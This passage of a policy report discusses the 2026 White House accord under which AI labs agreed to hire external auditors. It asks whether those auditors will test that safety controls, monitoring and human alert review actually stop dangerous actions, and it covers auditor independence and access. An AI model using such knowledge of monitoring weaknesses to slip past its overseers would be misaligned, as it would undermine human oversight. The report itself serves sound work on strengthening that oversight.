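Outside auditors will soon have a chance to ask for such tests. On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). No date is set for the auditors to finish.

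The accord, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, calls for auditors to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". If a company's written control is that a person reviews certain alerts, an auditor could interpret that phrase narrowly and only check the records to confirm that someone did. Under a broader interpretation, the control is meant to stop dangerous actions, and the auditor would need to find out how many it stops.

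The accord therefore permits a test of effectiveness but doesn't clearly require one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it specifies no single testing method or common auditor. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards, so they may hire auditors before anyone has decided what the controls must achieve. Those standards could still include a minimum catch rate for the people who review alerts.

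Auditors also depend on the companies that pay them. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Some auditors also want stricter rules. In the commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), one argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. This auditor would benefit from such rules, but the concern may still be valid.

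California may set a firmer standard. In September its governor signed laws on independent verification organisations and a registry of AI evaluators, and asked a group of experts whether the state should define what counts as an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Auditors' access will matter as much as the standard. Pistillo and colleagues report that redactions hid most of the decisive evidence in the most extensive independent assessment so far. An auditor who wants to test human approval needs permission to plant errors in the company's real review queue, choose them without the company's help, and publish how many the staff caught. If the contract provided only policies, training records and logs, the auditor could check only whether the reviews took place.
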